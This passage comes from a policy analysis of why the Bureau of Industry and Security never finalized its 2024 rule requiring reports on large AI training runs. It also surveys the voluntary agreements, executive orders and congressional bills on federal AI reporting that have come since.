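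Nine months later, on 4 September 2025, the Trump administration released its first regulatory agenda, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the agenda still listed the reporting rule at the final stage, more than seven months after Trump revoked the order behind it.

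The department did not copy all of the old list. In January 2024 BIS had proposed another rule, based partly on Biden's AI order, that would have made American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models. That rule was among the final-stage entries in December 2024 but is missing from the highlights published in September 2025. Someone therefore seems to have edited the list and kept the reporting rule, though the cloud rule may only have moved to a category that the highlights leave out.

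Agencies also use the agenda to announce withdrawals. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the September 2025 edition by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists two withdrawn rules. The reporting rule is not one of them, but the firm covers only trade rules, and its summary doesn't list the reporting rule as pending either.

There is less evidence about the rule after that. No autumn 2025 or spring 2026 edition of the Unified Agenda appeared, a gap that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) criticizes. The next agenda went online on 3 July 2026 and into the Federal Register on 14 August, according to LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* sorts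 the department's trade rules into short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn, but lists the reporting rule under none of them. This absence is no evidence either way, because the firm also left the rule out the year before, when it was certainly on the agenda.

BIS does not seem to have published a notice of withdrawal. By February 2026, FR Tracker, an independent site that matches proposed rules with final ones, had found no final rule for this proposal. Proposed rules do not expire, so BIS could return to it, but it would probably have to start again because the proposed text cites a revoked order as part of its legal authority and the public has had no chance to comment on any replacement for that order.

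### Whether BIS ran out of time

BIS had little time to finish a significant rule in the 101 days between the comment deadline and the inauguration. It had to read the comments, draft responses, revise the text and send it to the White House for review. It had also started late, proposing the rule seven and a half months after sending out the January 2024 survey.

Shortage of time cannot be the whole explanation, because BIS finished another large rule in the same months. On 26 September 2024, two weeks after the reporting proposal, it proposed to ban certain Chinese and Russian technology from cars that connect to the internet. It published the final rule 112 days later, on 16 January 2025. At that pace, the reporting rule would have come out on 1 January. BIS did have a slight head start on the car rule, since it had asked for public comments on the subject in March 2024 and knew most of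 the objections before it wrote its proposal.

The car rule may have mattered more to the department. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2025 includes the car rule, but not the reporting rule, among four BIS rules that the department called its most important. This is only limited evidence, because the list also omits the AI diffusion rule, which BIS published in January. Being listed also did not guarantee that a rule would be finished. By September 2025, BIS had completed the car rule and another listed rule on machines that make peptides, but a third, on foreign military and intelligence users, was still pending.

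The election also gave officials a reason not to hurry. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules issued in roughly the last five months of the old one by a simple majority in each house, if the president signs the resolution. Republicans had won both houses, and any final reporting rule would have fallen within that period. An agency may not reissue a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law allowing it, so an official who hoped that mandatory reporting would come back one day might have preferred to leave the proposal unfinished. This is an inference from the incentives, and no one at BIS seems to have said that they reasoned this way.

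BIS could have protected the rule from the new Congress by starting earlier and finalizing it by about the end of July 2024. At the car rule's pace, it would have had to propose the rule by 10 April, about eleven weeks after sending out the survey. Fenwick's *Access Control and Emerging Tech Remain Top Priorities in BIS Regulatory Agenda* describes an earlier agenda that still listed the rule as a planned proposal.

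Even a rule finished in July 2024 might not have lasted. Repealing it would have taken another rulemaking, but BIS could have stopped enforcing it at once, as it later did with the AI diffusion rule. Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS announced its intention to rescind that rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The new head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told staff not to enforce it in the meantime.

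### The revocation and the politics behind it

Trump's revocation of Biden's order is the best-documented explanation. BIS had described its proposal from the first sentence as a way to set up reporting under that order, and after the revocation nobody in the department had instructions to finish the rule. But BIS's power to demand reports did not come from the order, so a willing administration could have removed the references to Biden and issued the rule.

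Trump's administration was not willing to finalize the rule. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" in their July 2024 platform, before BIS published the proposal. In a fact sheet issued with Executive Order 14179, the White House complained that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies that develop and deploy AI. The fact sheet does not name the reporting requirement, but the White House probably had it in mind, because Biden's order mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies and reporting was the main thing it demanded of AI developers themselves.

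The pledge and the revocation together explain well enough why the new administration did not adopt the rule, but not why it left the rule on its agenda. It may have done so out of neglect. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as relatively inactive for most of the first year and a half of Trump's term and lists heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown among the causes. Or somebody may have wanted to keep the option open. Neglect seems likelier, because leaving an entry on a list takes no effort and nothing else suggests that the new leadership wanted the reports.

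### Chip exports and legal doubts

Another explanation is that BIS was busy with chip export controls. The reporting rule was one of 37 final-stage rules in Export Compliance Daily's list of December 2024, and many of the others dealt with exports of computing hardware. Hinckley Allen noted press reports from 14 October 2024, three days after comments closed, about new measures that officials were considering. These eventually led to the diffusion rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which limited how many advanced chips companies could sell to most countries. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same threshold as in the reporting rule.

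The two rules drew on partly different staff. The contact for questions about the reporting rule worked in the Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, which runs the industry surveys, not in the offices that write chip controls. But the same senior officials oversaw both. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary who signed the reporting proposal, was in charge of export administration. With ten weeks left and a choice between the two, it would have been natural for these officials to push the one aimed at China. This is also an inference. It is documented that BIS was working on both rules, but not that one delayed the other.

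The diffusion rule was also easier to issue. Export control law let BIS make it an interim final rule, which takes legal effect without prior public comment. Under the Defense Production Act, an agency can skip public comment only for a temporary rule in urgent circumstances.

BIS's silence about the reporting rule need not reflect a decision, since the agency later took more than a year over a repeal that its own leadership had announced. In May 2025 it said it would rescind the diffusion rule. It sent a final rule for that purpose to the White House on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it from review on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In July the department still listed a rule on chip exports among those it expected to issue within a year.

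Legal doubts are the least supported explanation. Republican officials and free-market groups had argued that the Defense Production Act did not allow the rule, and BIS's lawyers may have worried after *Loper Bright*. But BIS kept the rule at the final stage after reading the comments, and Trump has used the same act for munitions, so he has no general objection to it. Neither administration seems to have cited legal doubts as a reason for stopping.

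### Whether the comments changed anything

The comments could not have caused the Republican pledge, which was three months old when the comment period closed. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation got the outcome it wanted, and its complaint that reporting would slow innovation resembles the White House's, but both had drawn on the same political argument for a year. No final rule followed, although the trade associations had publicly asked only for a lighter one.

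The December 2024 agenda is the one faint sign of how BIS took the comments. After reading objections to the schedule, the thresholds and the use of email, BIS could have withdrawn the proposal, published a second one or gone on to a final rule. The agenda shows that it still planned a final rule, so the objections had not persuaded it to start over, at least officially. It is not known whether BIS had accepted any of them, for example by deciding to require two reports a year or to write a short form for companies with nothing new to report.

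A final rule would have come with BIS's written responses to the comments, because the Defense Production Act requires an agency to publish them with the regulation. Draft responses may exist in BIS's files. Anyone could request them under FOIA, but BIS could withhold them under an exemption for internal deliberations, and could also argue that it has not made a final decision.

California now requires incident reports and protects employees who raise concerns, much as the Future of Life Institute and Palisade Research wanted, but the dates suggest that the comments were not the source of these rules. The legislature had put both ideas into an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, nearly two weeks before the BIS comment deadline. The groups and the legislators were probably drawing on the same proposals.

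### What the revocation left in place

BIS can still send a mandatory questionnaire to an AI developer, because revoking Biden's order left section 705 of the Defense Production Act and the survey regulations in place. The main uncertainty is whether Congress has extended the act.

BIS could collect most of the information the rule would have provided by sending the same companies the same questionnaire four times a year. It would lose the automatic notice, so a company it had not heard of could plan a large training run and would not have to report it until asked. That gap is small at present because few companies can train at that scale, and all of them are well known. The quarterly surveys would arguably also be easier to defend in court, because BIS has always done surveys.

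There is no public sign that BIS has surveyed AI developers again since January 2024. It presumably still has the answers from that survey, but they are nearly three years old and describe models the companies have since replaced.

The 2024 proposal would only have let BIS ask questions about AI models, but BIS has meanwhile used a much stronger power over them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic took two models offline after BIS sent it an export directive, and the Commerce Department reversed the decision weeks later, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026). BIS issued the directive without the regular reports that the rule would have supplied. It is impossible to say whether better information would have led to a different directive or to none.

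### Federal reporting since 2025

The government now learns about advanced models mostly through voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for dangers to national security. Officials can learn things from testing that they would not learn from any quarterly form. But developers can decline to take part, and the agreements do not give the government a list of large training runs or clusters.

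The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

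The accord and the 2024 proposal have different aims. An auditor who reports to a company's board can examine its safety work more closely than a BIS official reading answers to a questionnaire. But the accord's published outline does not require a company to tell the government when it is about to train a model or where its chips are. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle did not sign the accord. All three rent out computing power on a large scale, so the BIS threshold for clusters would probably have covered them.

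Trump has also raised the possibility of a federal reporting duty, but one meant to override conflicting state AI laws. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to open a proceeding on a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models. Such a standard might leave companies with less to report than they have now under California's SB 53. It is doubtful that Congress has given the commission any power over AI developers, and the commission does not seem to have adopted a standard.

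Some members of Congress want to go much further than BIS did. In December 2024 a group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department that would review the largest models, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. In September 2025 Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the BIS proposal, and set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not release a model without taking part, and would have to hand over information on request, including the model weights. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, while the maximum fine for refusing to answer a BIS survey is $10,000. Congress has not passed the bill.
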